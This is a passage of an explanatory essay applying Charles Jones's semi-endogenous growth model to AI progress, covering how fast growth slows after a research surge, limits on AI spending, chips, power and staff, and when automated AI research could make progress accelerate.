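Each of these increases alone would have caused a burst of growth and then a level effect. Because they came one after another at a fairly even pace, growth held steady at a rate higher than the country could sustain. Jones calls this a *constant growth path*. Growth rates are also constant on a balanced growth path, but on a constant growth path something is rising that will eventually hit a limit.

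He divided up the growth in output per hour between 1950 and 1993, which was 2 per cent a year. Labour economists estimated that a year of schooling raises a worker's output by about 7 per cent, so four extra years raised it by about 28 per cent, or 0.6 percentage points a year. For research, he counted scientists and engineers in the five countries, whose number had grown by 4.8 per cent a year. Of this, 1.2 points came from a growing workforce and 3.6 from a rising share of workers in research. He then set r at about 0.27, the value that made all the parts add up to the observed total. Multiplying the two research figures by r gives almost 1 percentage point of growth a year from the rising research share and 0.3 from the growing workforce.

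In his 2021 paper, Jones repeated the exercise for income per person since the 1950s, this time assuming that r was one third and adding two more sources of growth. One was the rise in the share of people who work, as more women took jobs. The other was a better allocation of workers and capital among firms and occupations, which he estimated roughly from research into the decline of discrimination against women and Black Americans.

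| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Why it must end, or why it can go on |
|---|---|---|
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | At most, everybody can be a researcher |
| More schooling | 0.5 | People can't study for longer than they live |
| Better allocation of workers and capital | 0.3 | Nothing is left to gain once the allocation is the best possible |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 | At most, everybody can work |
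| Population growth | 0.3 | Lasts for as long as the population grows |

Everything except population growth is transitory in Jones's sense, and together these transitory sources make up 85 per cent of the total. Schooling may already have stopped contributing, since the shares of young Americans who finish high school and college have been roughly level since the 1990s.

These figures are approximate. Jones calls the 2021 version a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it can't determine r and the growth of the research share separately because they affect growth only through their product. But the conclusion that most growth was transitory is fairly robust within the model. In the 2002 paper, the lasting part is between 3 and 20 per cent of growth for values of r from 0.05 to 0.33. Even if a quarter of growth had come from causes outside the model, schooling and the research share would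 still explain at least 60 per cent of growth.

The accounting can't test the model it is based on. In a second-wave model, a larger share of people in research permanently raises the growth rate, so the largest item in the table wouldn't be transitory.

The rise in the share of workers who do research must end, but not necessarily soon. Less than 1 per cent of the workforce in these countries did research by the official definition in 1993, and at 3.6 per cent a year that share could rise for more than a century before it reached everybody. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, attributed more than three quarters of growth since 1950 to schooling and research. They expected a slowdown at some point, but thought that the rise of China, India and other emerging economies might allow a few more decades of rapid growth in the number of researchers.

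An earlier surge in American investment ended without a slowdown in growth. According to the economic historian Paul David, whose work Jones cites, much of the country's growth in the nineteenth century came from a rising rate of investment in machines and buildings. That rise stopped because investment couldn't take up an ever larger share of income, but schooling and research took over as sources of growth. A new source could take over again. Fernald and Jones mention the possibility, which they call speculative, that machines will replace workers to some extent and so raise growth.

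The same logic applies to AI laboratories, but on a much shorter timescale. A research share that grows by 3.6 per cent a year takes about 128 years to rise a hundredfold. Research input that triples every year takes a little over four years, so it will reach any limits on money, chips and staff much sooner. The transition equation then implies a slowdown, unless AI systems that do research take over from the surge in driving progress.

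### How quickly growth returns to its steady rate

Close to the steady state, the gap between the growth rate and its long-run value shrinks at the rate λ times $g_R$, the growth rate of research input. For a whole country this is very slow. If research input grows by 1 per cent a year, the gap takes 69 years to halve when λ is 1 and 277 years when λ is a quarter.

Jones warns that these figures are misleading because they apply only when growth is already near its steady rate. He asked what would happen if the research share stopped rising while productivity was growing at 1.46 per cent a year, its average from 1950 to 1993. With lambda at 1 and r at one third, the exact solution takes 21 years, rather than 69, to bring growth halfway down to its steady rate. If r is 0.05, it takes less than four. The decline is faster because the drag in the transition equation is proportional to the growth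 rate. When growth is far above what research input can sustain, difficulty builds up quickly and growth falls quickly. In the AI example, the gap likewise halves in 1.8 years straight after the surge, but takes 6.9 years to halve near the new steady state.

*Is the Asymptotic Speed of Convergence a Good Proxy for the Transitional Growth Path?* reaches a similar conclusion about richer models of research. In it, Papageorgiou and Perez-Sebastian (2007) compared a model in which people also accumulate skills with one in which they don't, and found that judging the two by their speed of convergence near the steady state could be misleading. They recommend following the whole path from a starting point far from the steady state, where AI laboratories are likely to be after several years of rapid expansion.

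Jones gives a formula for the exact time it takes growth to move halfway from a starting rate $g_0$ to its steady rate $g^*$:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{\beta\, g^*}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{g_0 + g^*}{g_0}\right)$$

For a steady rate of 1 per cent a year, roughly the average for American productivity over half a century, he obtains these times:

| Beta | Years to get halfway from 2% to 1% | Years to get halfway from 4% to 1% |
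|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 203 | 112 |
| 1 | 41 | 22 |
| 3 | 14 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 |

The time a country takes to get halfway back ranges from four years to two centuries, mostly because beta varies. With a beta of 3, which Jones takes as typical of the economy as a whole, it takes about a decade. With the beta of chips, the temporary effect of a research boom would last beyond the lifetimes of the people who funded it.

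These times don't apply to AI, because they also depend on the steady growth rate. If all growth rates are twenty times as high, every transition is twenty times as fast. For a beta of 1, growth falling from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent gets halfway in 41 years, while growth falling from 40 per cent to 20 per cent gets halfway in two. So the economists' finding that transitions last for decades is no reason to expect AI progress to take decades to slow once spending levels off. Unless beta for AI is very low, much of the slowdown should come within a few years.

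All these calculations take the path of research input as given, but firms and governments change their research budgets in response to what research yields. In *Transitional Dynamics in Aggregate Models of Innovative Investment*, Atkeson, Burstein and Chatzikonstantinou (2019) study models in which firms choose how much to invest in innovation. They show that two summary statistics are enough to describe how productivity changes over time in several standard models of this kind. Jones notes that transitions in these models are also long, even though research can be reallocated along the way.

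Slow transitions also matter for policy. Economists sometimes say that research subsidies can't affect growth in *non-scale* models, such as the semi-endogenous model, where a larger research force doesn't raise the long-run growth rate. Steger (2003), in *The Segerstrom Model*, calculated the speed of convergence in a well-known model of this type and concluded that the claim needs qualifying, because the transition is too important to ignore. Similarly, an increase in a laboratory's budget that doesn't affect long-run growth can still determine which laboratory is ahead for the next five or ten years.

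Research also needs equipment, which has to accumulate, and this complicates the path of progress. Under plausible conditions, the model in Eicher and Turnovsky (2001), *Transitional dynamics in a two-sector non-scale growth model*, has a two-dimensional path of adjustment, so capital and knowledge don't have to approach their steady paths together. In the single transition equation, by contrast, growth moves towards its long-run rate without overshooting, as long as research input grows at a constant rate.

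Overshooting is possible when knowledge can become obsolete. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with capital, a knowledge stock that loses some of its value each period, and research spending that is a fixed share of output. More knowledge can make new ideas harder to find, but it also raises output and therefore research spending. If the combined effect on new ideas isn't negative, and returns diminish strongly enough, the economy reaches its balanced path from any starting point. If the effect is moderately negative, the balanced path is still stable for an economy that starts close to it.

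If the combined effect is negative enough, the economy can swing back and forth. Suppose knowledge has risen above its balanced path. New ideas then become so hard to find that they no longer make up for the knowledge that becomes obsolete, so the stock of knowledge falls. Discovery then becomes easier, and the stock rises above the path again. For a special case, Le Van and colleagues prove that two-period cycles exist and that, under a stronger condition, cycles of any length exist. They describe the parameter values behind their most erratic paths as a theoretical stress test, not an estimate of any real economy. It is also unclear whether a training algorithm becomes obsolete in the required sense, since it usually stays in use until someone finds a better one.

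## How long can spending, chips and staff keep growing this fast?

After a surge in research input, progress slows unless AI takes over as the driver, so the date of a slowdown depends on how long AI developers can keep multiplying their chips, staff and budgets. These are the latest growth rates:

| Input | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of leading AI laboratories | 2- to 3-fold a year | 2023–2025 |
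| World stock of AI chips, by computing power | 3.3-fold a year (doubling every seven months) | 2026 estimate |
| Compute used to train notable models | 4- to 5-fold a year | Since 2010 |
| US spending on AI compute | More than 2.4-fold a year | 2024 and 2025 |
| Capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | About 1.8-fold | 2025 to 2026 |

Cunningham and colleagues collect the estimates for staff, chips and training compute, mostly from Epoch AI. The staff figure counts all employees, not just researchers, and data on training compute since 2024 are scarce. Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and the chips inside them. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Is Compute the New Oil?*. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total of their October forecasts for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion.

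Computing power grows faster than spending because each dollar buys more of it every year, but most of the growth comes from higher spending. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American spending on AI compute grew by over 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, and raw capacity by over 200 per cent. At the lower end of both estimates, capacity tripled each year while spending rose 2.4-fold, so a dollar bought about 25 per cent more capacity each year. In log units, spending accounts for about 80 per cent of the growth. If budgets stopped growing, most of the growth in compute would eventually stop too.

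### Chips, power and people

For now, physical supply seems to be a tighter limit than money. Kantrowitz reports in *Can AI Keep Growing Exponentially?* that Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that demand for compute still exceeds supply. Prices support his argument. Chips normally get cheaper as they age, but between August and October 2026 Amazon raised one of its hourly prices for an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, from $5.19 to $5.97. Microsoft also cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

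Supply grew so fast in the first years of the boom partly because much of the industry already existed. Before ChatGPT's release in 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could easily switch to designs for AI. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) calls this an overhang of untapped potential, parts of which will eventually run out. (It estimates that AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, or almost fivefold a year, well above Epoch AI's estimate.) Once AI takes most of the output of existing factories, further growth has to wait for new ones. The same is true of the fast memory that AI chips need.

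Waiting times also affect how much investors will commit. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They would rather expand tenfold and see the returns before deciding on the next step. If each tenfold step takes two years from decision to results, compute can grow 3.2-fold a year. If it takes three years, growth falls to 2.2-fold a year, even if every step succeeds and money is plentiful. Larger data centres take longer to build and connect to the grid, so this limit tightens as projects grow.

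It is less clear whether electricity will run short before 2030. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for each leading model could keep growing at current rates until around 2030 without hitting fundamental bottlenecks in energy production or chip manufacturing. Experts disagree about what happens after that, partly because of energy.

Current building plans look too small for the whole stock of chips to keep growing 3.3-fold a year. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* quotes a JP Morgan projection that developers will build 122 gigawatts of data-centre capacity between 2026 and 2030. Five years of 3.3-fold growth would multiply computing power by about 390. Even if chips did 40 per cent more computing per watt each year, electricity use would rise 73-fold. The 122 new gigawatts would cover that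 only if all AI chips together drew less than 2 gigawatts at the start, and they already draw many times that. So either the projection is far too low or the stock of chips will grow much more slowly than it does now.

The supply of skilled people also limits growth. A laboratory that doubles or triples its staff every year is 32 to 243 times as large after five years. It can do that for a while by hiring from its rivals, but the field as a whole can't. After Meta bid for the best-regarded researchers, between 50 and a few hundred people across the laboratories received huge sums, according to the investor's essay *Random thoughts while gazing at the misty AI Frontier*. These sums suggest that the shortage is worst among top researchers, who take the longest to train.

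A hiring limit would slow the growth of research input without stopping it. Cunningham and colleagues measure this growth as the average growth of staff and compute, weighted by each one's share of spending. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went on researchers' salaries. If staff and compute both triple every year, research input grows at 1.1 a year in log units. If hiring then stopped and compute kept tripling, it would grow at about 0.73.

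Local opposition has had a smaller effect so far. Protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion have fallen through in three years, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The $85 billion is about 12 per cent of what the four largest companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. Opposition could become a real constraint if states or the federal government backed it.

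### When the companies' own money runs out

Until recently the largest companies could pay for their data centres out of earnings. In the first nine months of 2025, the four companies' operations brought in $144 billion more cash than the companies invested. In the same months of 2026 the surplus was $1.3 billion, according to a Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Investment had risen by 93 per cent to $497 billion, while cash from operations had risen by only 24 per cent to $498 billion. If both grew at those rates for another year, the companies would be about $340 billion short in the first nine months of 2027.

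Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have already begun to borrow, issuing $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The same article cites a Bank of America estimate that their capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash would cover. The largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their third-quarter results, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Lower share prices don't prevent companies from borrowing, but they make the next expansion harder to justify to shareholders.

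Financial analysts seem to expect growth to level off soon. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calculated from consensus forecasts that capital spending by the big data-centre operators will rise from 1.4 per cent of American GDP in 2025 to about 3 per cent a year between 2027 and 2029 (reported in Asianet Newsable, *Apollo's Torsten Slok Says AI Capex Is Growing Nearly Twice As Fast*). Slok's point was that a boom this fast can also reverse quickly. But spending that stays at a constant share of GDP grows no faster than the economy, so the forecasts already imply that the surge will end in only a year or two.

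They may well be wrong. In January 2026, the four companies' spending forecasts for the year totaled about $640 billion. By October, the total had risen to at least $720 billion. Fitzgerald thinks the companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

### Years until spending reaches 1, 3 and 10 per cent of world GDP

Even with willing lenders, capital spending can't outgrow the world economy indefinitely. The time until it reaches a share *s* of world GDP is

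$$t = \frac{\ln(s/s_0)}{\ln G - \ln 1.05}$$

where $s_0$ is the present share and *G* is the factor by which spending grows each year. The calculation assumes that world GDP is $120 trillion in 2026 and grows by 5 per cent a year in dollars, including inflation. Spending starts at $730 billion, the middle of the four companies' forecasts for 2026, which makes the present share 0.61 per cent.

| Yearly growth of spending | Years to 1% | Years to 3% | Years to 10% |
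|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (the pace from 2025 to 2026) | 0.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 1.6-fold (roughly Bank of America's estimate for 2027) | 1.2 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 1.4-fold (roughly Fitzgerald's expectation for 2027) | 1.7 | 5.5 | 9.7 |
| 1.2-fold | 3.7 | 12.0 | 21.0 |

At the present pace of 1.8-fold growth a year, four companies would be spending 3 per cent of world GDP in 2029 and 10 per cent, or about $15 trillion, in 2031. Investment of every kind takes roughly a quarter of world GDP, so AI would then absorb about two fifths of all investment. For comparison, American housing investment peaked at 6.6 per cent of the country's GDP in 2005, just before the crash. The present pace seems unlikely to last past 2030 unless AI has made the economy grow much faster.

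The starting figure is debatable because it includes spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out every other buyer, such as SpaceX, which plans to invest $278 billion in 2027. But it matters less than the growth rate. If the true total were twice as large, spending growing 1.8-fold a year would reach each ceiling only 1.3 years earlier.

Suppose spending reaches its ceiling and then grows with GDP, at 5 per cent a year. If a dollar still buys 25 per cent more computing power each year, the amount of computing power added grows only 1.3-fold a year. Growth in the total stock slows more gradually, because even constant purchases add to it. If no chips wore out, the stock would grow about 1.9-fold in the first year after the boom, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, down from 3.3-fold in the boom's last year. Its growth would eventually approach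 1.3-fold a year, which in log units is less than a quarter of the boom rate. In the semi-endogenous model, efficiency growth would eventually fall by the same proportion if compute were the only research input.

The economist Basil Halperin calls this problem "running out of GDP" in a paper that Cunningham and colleagues, including Halperin, listed as forthcoming in September 2026. According to their summary, productivity might not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research.

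Older extrapolations arrive at similar dates. The Brussels think tank Bruegel used estimates that the cost of training a leading model rises about 2.5-fold a year to project a cost of $60 billion per model in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035. The article, *The tension between AI and productivity* in World Commerce Review, calls the 2035 figure not very plausible. The 2030 figure, though, is less than a tenth of what the four companies plan to spend this year. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then. Otherwise, it estimates, repeating this decade's growth in training compute would take until about 2050.

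### The case that investment will keep rising

The best argument for continued growth is that the chips pay for themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the payback time of an AI data centre at about one year, based on market prices for renting its chips. Few investments do as well, so companies earning such returns should be able to borrow even when their own cash runs out. A large increase in capacity could lower rental prices and lengthen the payback time. Prices hadn't fallen by October 2026, when Amazon and several smaller providers were raising them.

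The companies' commitments and plans also extend well past 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, thinks its cloud business can grow by over 40 per cent in each of the next two years and become a trillion-dollar business in five to ten years. He told investors that "we can fund this plan". Executives have reasons to sound confident on an earnings call, but purchase commitments are expensive to get out of.

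GDP isn't a fixed limit on spending, because AI could raise it, and revenue from AI could pay for more chips. The strength of this feedback loop depends on what customers will pay for.

The commitments and rental prices make continued growth likely through 2027 and probably through 2028, but they don't support expecting it to stay at 1.8-fold a year. At 1.4-fold a year, spending could rise for almost a decade before it reached 10 per cent of world GDP. Investment could therefore set records every year into the 2030s while its growth rate, which is what matters for the pace of progress, fell steadily.

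### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate how much later AI would reach certain milestones if compute grew more slowly. They measure progress by METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. The horizon for a 50 per cent success rate doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

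Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute (training compute times efficiency). Efficiency follows Jones's equation, with experimental compute as the only research input, so in the long run it grows at r times the growth rate of experimental compute, $g_E$. If training compute grows at $g_C$, the time horizon grows at

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\,(g_C + r\,g_E)$$

where ε is the elasticity of the time horizon to effective compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate *g*, this becomes $ε(1+r)g$. The time horizon then grows in proportion to compute, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues put ε at about 0.45, so if r is 1 the horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as compute.

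The proportionality holds only if ε is constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, and a single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within the groups they compared. The line flattened somewhat at the top, partly because some models had too little training data for their size. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95 per cent. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive, since it comes from only two families.

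The main scenario uses OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025, and assumes that growth continues afterwards at the 2029–2030 rate. Compute then grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and more slowly after that. In this scenario, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, four years later than if the old trend had continued. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require happens after growth has slowed.

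If the flattening in the test is real and the elasticity falls as compute rises, a one-week horizon at 50 per cent reliability arrives seven years late, compared with two in the main version of the model. Adding human researchers to the model makes less difference. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, and if that continued while compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

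Another simplification probably makes the delays too long. Whitfill and colleagues assume that efficiency growth adjusts at once when compute growth changes, because the adjustment takes only months when compute is growing very fast. The adjustment takes longer after a slowdown. If lambda is 0.5 and compute grows 1.3-fold a year, as under the GDP ceiling, then once efficiency growth is close to its new steady rate, the remaining gap takes about five years to halve. Algorithms would keep improving faster than that rate during this time.

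Whitfill and colleagues point out that the model also rules out returns-driven acceleration by assumption. Its only input to research is experimental compute, so neither human nor AI labour can speed research up. The METR paper that introduced time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of those horizons somewhat. But it also predicts substantial automation of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for a one-month horizon (about 167 working hours). If that is right, AI could be doing much of the research before it reaches the milestones that a compute slowdown would delay most.

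## When does AI doing its own research make progress speed itself up?

So far the model has assumed that people buy research input. When AI systems do research, better algorithms also increase this input, because they produce better or cheaper AI researchers. The size of the increase depends on another elasticity, ψ (psi), which is the percentage by which research input rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent and the numbers of people and chips stay the same.

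### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

With people and chips fixed, R is proportional to A to the power psi. Substituting this into Charles Jones's equation, $g_A = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$, gives

$$g_A = k\,A^{\lambda\psi-\beta}$$

where *k* collects the constants. The growth rate rises with efficiency only if the exponent is positive, so λψ has to be larger than β. Dividing both by β turns this into a condition on the returns to research:

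$$r\,\psi > 1$$

If rψ is below 1, progress slows over time. If it equals 1, efficiency grows exponentially. If it is above 1, each gain in efficiency raises the growth rate, so the acceleration sustains itself.

When research input was constant, $1/g_A$ rose by β every year. With feedback it follows

$$\frac{1}{g_A(t)} = \frac{1}{g_0} - (\lambda\psi-\beta)\,t$$

Suppose lambda and beta are both 0.5, so r is 1, and efficiency initially grows at a rate of 1 a year, or 2.7-fold. The table gives its growth rate for four values of psi.

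| Year | ψ = 0 (no feedback) | ψ = 0.5 | ψ = 1 | ψ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Infinite |

A psi of 0.5 makes a real difference. Efficiency rises 16-fold in four years, compared with 9-fold without feedback. But progress still slows.

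With constant elasticities, any value of rψ above 1 leads to infinite efficiency at a definite date, though that date can be far off. If ψ were 1.02 instead of 1.5, efficiency would become infinite after 100 years instead of four.

### AI researchers who write papers

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the three outcomes with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed set of computers runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Progress comes only from these papers, and their only effect is to reduce the computing power each AI researcher needs. Each time efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many researchers: two, then four, then eight.

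Suppose discoveries get harder, so that each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The first doubling takes two papers, which one researcher writes in two months. The second takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. Each doubling takes 50 per cent longer than the last because the number of papers triples while the workforce only doubles.

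If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second needs three papers, which two researchers write in 1.5 months. The third takes 1.125 months, and every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Since the first takes two months, infinitely many doublings fit into 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months.

| Papers needed, relative to the previous doubling | Months for each of the first four doublings | Returns to research (r) | Outcome |
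|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 0.63 | Progress fades |
| 2 times | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 times | 2, 1.5, 1.125, 0.84 | 1.7 | Infinite efficiency in month 8 |

r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research, measured here by the number of papers. If total research must triple for efficiency to double, that is about 1.58 doublings of research, since 2 to the power 1.58 is about 3, so r is 1/1.58, or about 0.63. If research must grow by a factor of 1.5 instead, that is about 0.585 doublings, so r is about 1.7. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, so psi is 1 and the threshold is an r of 1.

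The toy model assumes that two researchers write twice as many papers as one, so lambda is 1. If they partly duplicated each other's work and lambda were 0.5, two researchers would write only 1.41 papers a month. The second doubling in the fast case would then take 2.1 months instead of 1.5, and progress would slow down. The value of r would fall from 1.7 to 0.85.

It also leaves out any gain in the quality of the AI researchers, counting only how efficiently they run. To include quality, Forethought counts an improvement as a doubling if it adds as much to the AI's total cognitive output as a doubling of efficiency would. This broader definition is reasonable, but it makes r harder to measure because nobody has a good unit for cognitive output. Estimates of r for AI software range from below 1 to above 1, so Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* puts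 the chance that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50 per cent.

Steady exponential growth seems the least likely of the three outcomes, since r would have to be exactly 1. Eth and Davidson suggest that people's reactions could still keep progress close to exponential. Governments might tighten the rules when progress seemed too fast and loosen them when it seemed too slow, as many did with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

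### Full automation is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary

Progress in the toy model fades when each doubling needs three times the papers, even though no human works in it. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, reach a similar result for a whole economy. In their model, machines do all the research, and people invest part of the economy's output in more machines. Growth explodes only if beta is below 1. In Bloom and colleagues' table, chips would meet this condition with a beta of 0.2, but wheat, corn and the American economy as a whole would not.

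Beta might change once machines do the research. Discoveries get harder partly because researchers have to learn more and more before they can add anything new, a problem called the *burden of knowledge*. An AI that can absorb far more knowledge than any person might escape this burden. Discoveries also get harder because researchers find the easy ideas first, which economists compare to fishing out a pond. Aghion and colleagues write that AI might overcome the researchers' limits, but "it would not change what is in the pond".

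Acceleration can also sustain itself while people still do part of the research. Suppose AI supplies a constant share *s* of research effort, in the sense that 1 per cent more AI labour raises research input by *s* per cent. If doubling efficiency doubles AI labour, psi equals *s*, and the condition becomes

$$r\,s > 1$$

For progress to speed itself up, r has to be above 2 if AI supplies half the research effort, but only above 1.25 if it supplies 80 per cent. A laboratory with an r of 3 could therefore speed up its own progress while people supplied half the effort, but one with an r of 0.9 couldn't do so even with full automation.

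In an example from Aghion and colleagues, machines do half the tasks in research and half the tasks in producing goods. If beta is 0.5 and output rises in proportion to the stock of ideas, output becomes infinite in finite time. Charles Jones acknowledges in a note on his copy of the chapter that one step of the published proof was wrong, but Philip Trammell has since supplied a correct proof. The feedback in this example runs partly through investment across the whole economy, so the example doesn't show that half-automated software research could explode on a fixed stock of chips.

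### When people become the bottleneck

A constant share is a strong assumption. It holds if AI and human labour have an *elasticity of substitution* of exactly 1, which means that a 1 per cent change in their relative price changes a laboratory's relative use of them by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements. Each is of limited use without more of the other, and AI's share of research effort falls as AI becomes abundant. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) describe how, when inputs are strong complements, output ends up growing only as fast as the slowest-growing input, whose share of output approaches 100 per cent.

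Suppose AI does half the tasks in every research project and people do the other half, with no two tasks done at the same time. The two halves initially take equally long, and the human staff never grows. If AI labour doubles, the AI half takes half as long, so the project takes three quarters as long as before. Even with infinite AI labour, the human half would take as long as before, so the speed of research can at most double.

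In the next table, AI labour is assumed to grow in proportion to efficiency, with lambda at 1 and r at 3. These assumptions are generous, since full automation with an r of 3 would make progress accelerate very sharply.

| AI labour, relative to the start | AI's share of research effort (s) | Research input, relative to the start | r needed for acceleration | Growth rate of efficiency, relative to the start |
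|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 33% | 1.33 | 3 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.60 | 5 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 9% | 1.82 | 11 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.98 | 101 | 0.43 |

The laboratory meets the condition at the start, because *r* times *s* is 1.5. But the growth rate peaks only 6 per cent above its starting value, when AI labour has doubled, and then falls permanently.

Benjamin Jones (2025) studies such bottlenecks in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. (He and Charles Jones, who proposed the growth equation, both worked with Aghion.) In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between machines and people. A small gain in machine productivity speeds up progress in proportion to the share of the budget spent on machines. In American and OECD statistics, about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, so a 1 per cent gain would speed up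 progress by about a third of 1 per cent. If tasks are complements, the share falls as machines improve, and each further gain speeds up progress by less.

With complements as strong as in the example above, infinitely productive machines would speed up research by a factor of only 2.25, even if AI replaced every microscope, building and chemical that research budgets pay for. If AI could do only half of this non-labour work, the factor would be 1.44.

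Automating more tasks has a much larger effect. Benjamin Jones assumes machines already do half of all research tasks and calculates how much faster research would go if infinitely capable AI also took over some of the tasks people do now.

| Share of people's present tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up of research |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |
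| All | No limit |

A tenfold speed-up is impossible until AI has taken over roughly half of people's tasks, however productive it is at the tasks it already does. If AI took over 80 per cent of people's tasks, machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as before to reach that speed-up.

The strength of the bottlenecks is less certain. An earlier study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated them for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the median was about as strong as these figures assume. But the study measured how the abilities of people in a team combine, and people and machines may combine differently. His more direct evidence is that a computer takes a minute to run a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has sped up far less. He expects few bottlenecks, though, in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking,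 such as pure mathematics and software design. AI research is partly like that, but its experiments also need chips, which may limit it as human labour does.

All of these speed-ups are one-time multiples, because AI quality is a given input to the model and progress does not improve it. In Charles Jones's equation, they would produce only level effects.

### How fast tasks have to be automated

Human researchers are a lasting bottleneck only if they keep the same tasks. Aghion and colleagues compare a single round of automation with continuing automation. When tasks are complements and beta is above 0, a single round leaves long-run growth unchanged, because progress eventually depends on the number of human researchers again. But if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, a fixed staff concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, and long-run growth is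 higher.

In the example with consecutive tasks, once AI's own part takes almost no time, halving the number of human tasks quadruples research input, because the project waits on half as many tasks and each has twice as many people working on it. If a laboratory automated 10 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year, its research input would grow by 23 per cent a year without any new staff. With an r of 1, efficiency would also grow by 23 per cent a year. This growth rate is steady, and would accelerate only if each year's progress also sped up automation.

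Suppose every doubling of efficiency lets AI take over the same fraction of the remaining human tasks. With an r of 1, acceleration sustains itself only if research input more than doubles each time. Cutting the remaining tasks by 29 per cent doubles research input, because 1 divided by the square of 0.71 is about 2. Any larger cut is therefore enough to sustain acceleration, even though some human tasks always remain.

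*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general model that leads to a similar conclusion, that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI automates tasks fast enough. The main question is therefore whether AI will keep taking over tasks at a sufficient rate, or whether some will prove too hard to automate, such as, possibly, judging which research questions matter. If humans always have to do even a small set of tasks, progress can accelerate until little else is left to automate, but then the acceleration has to fade.

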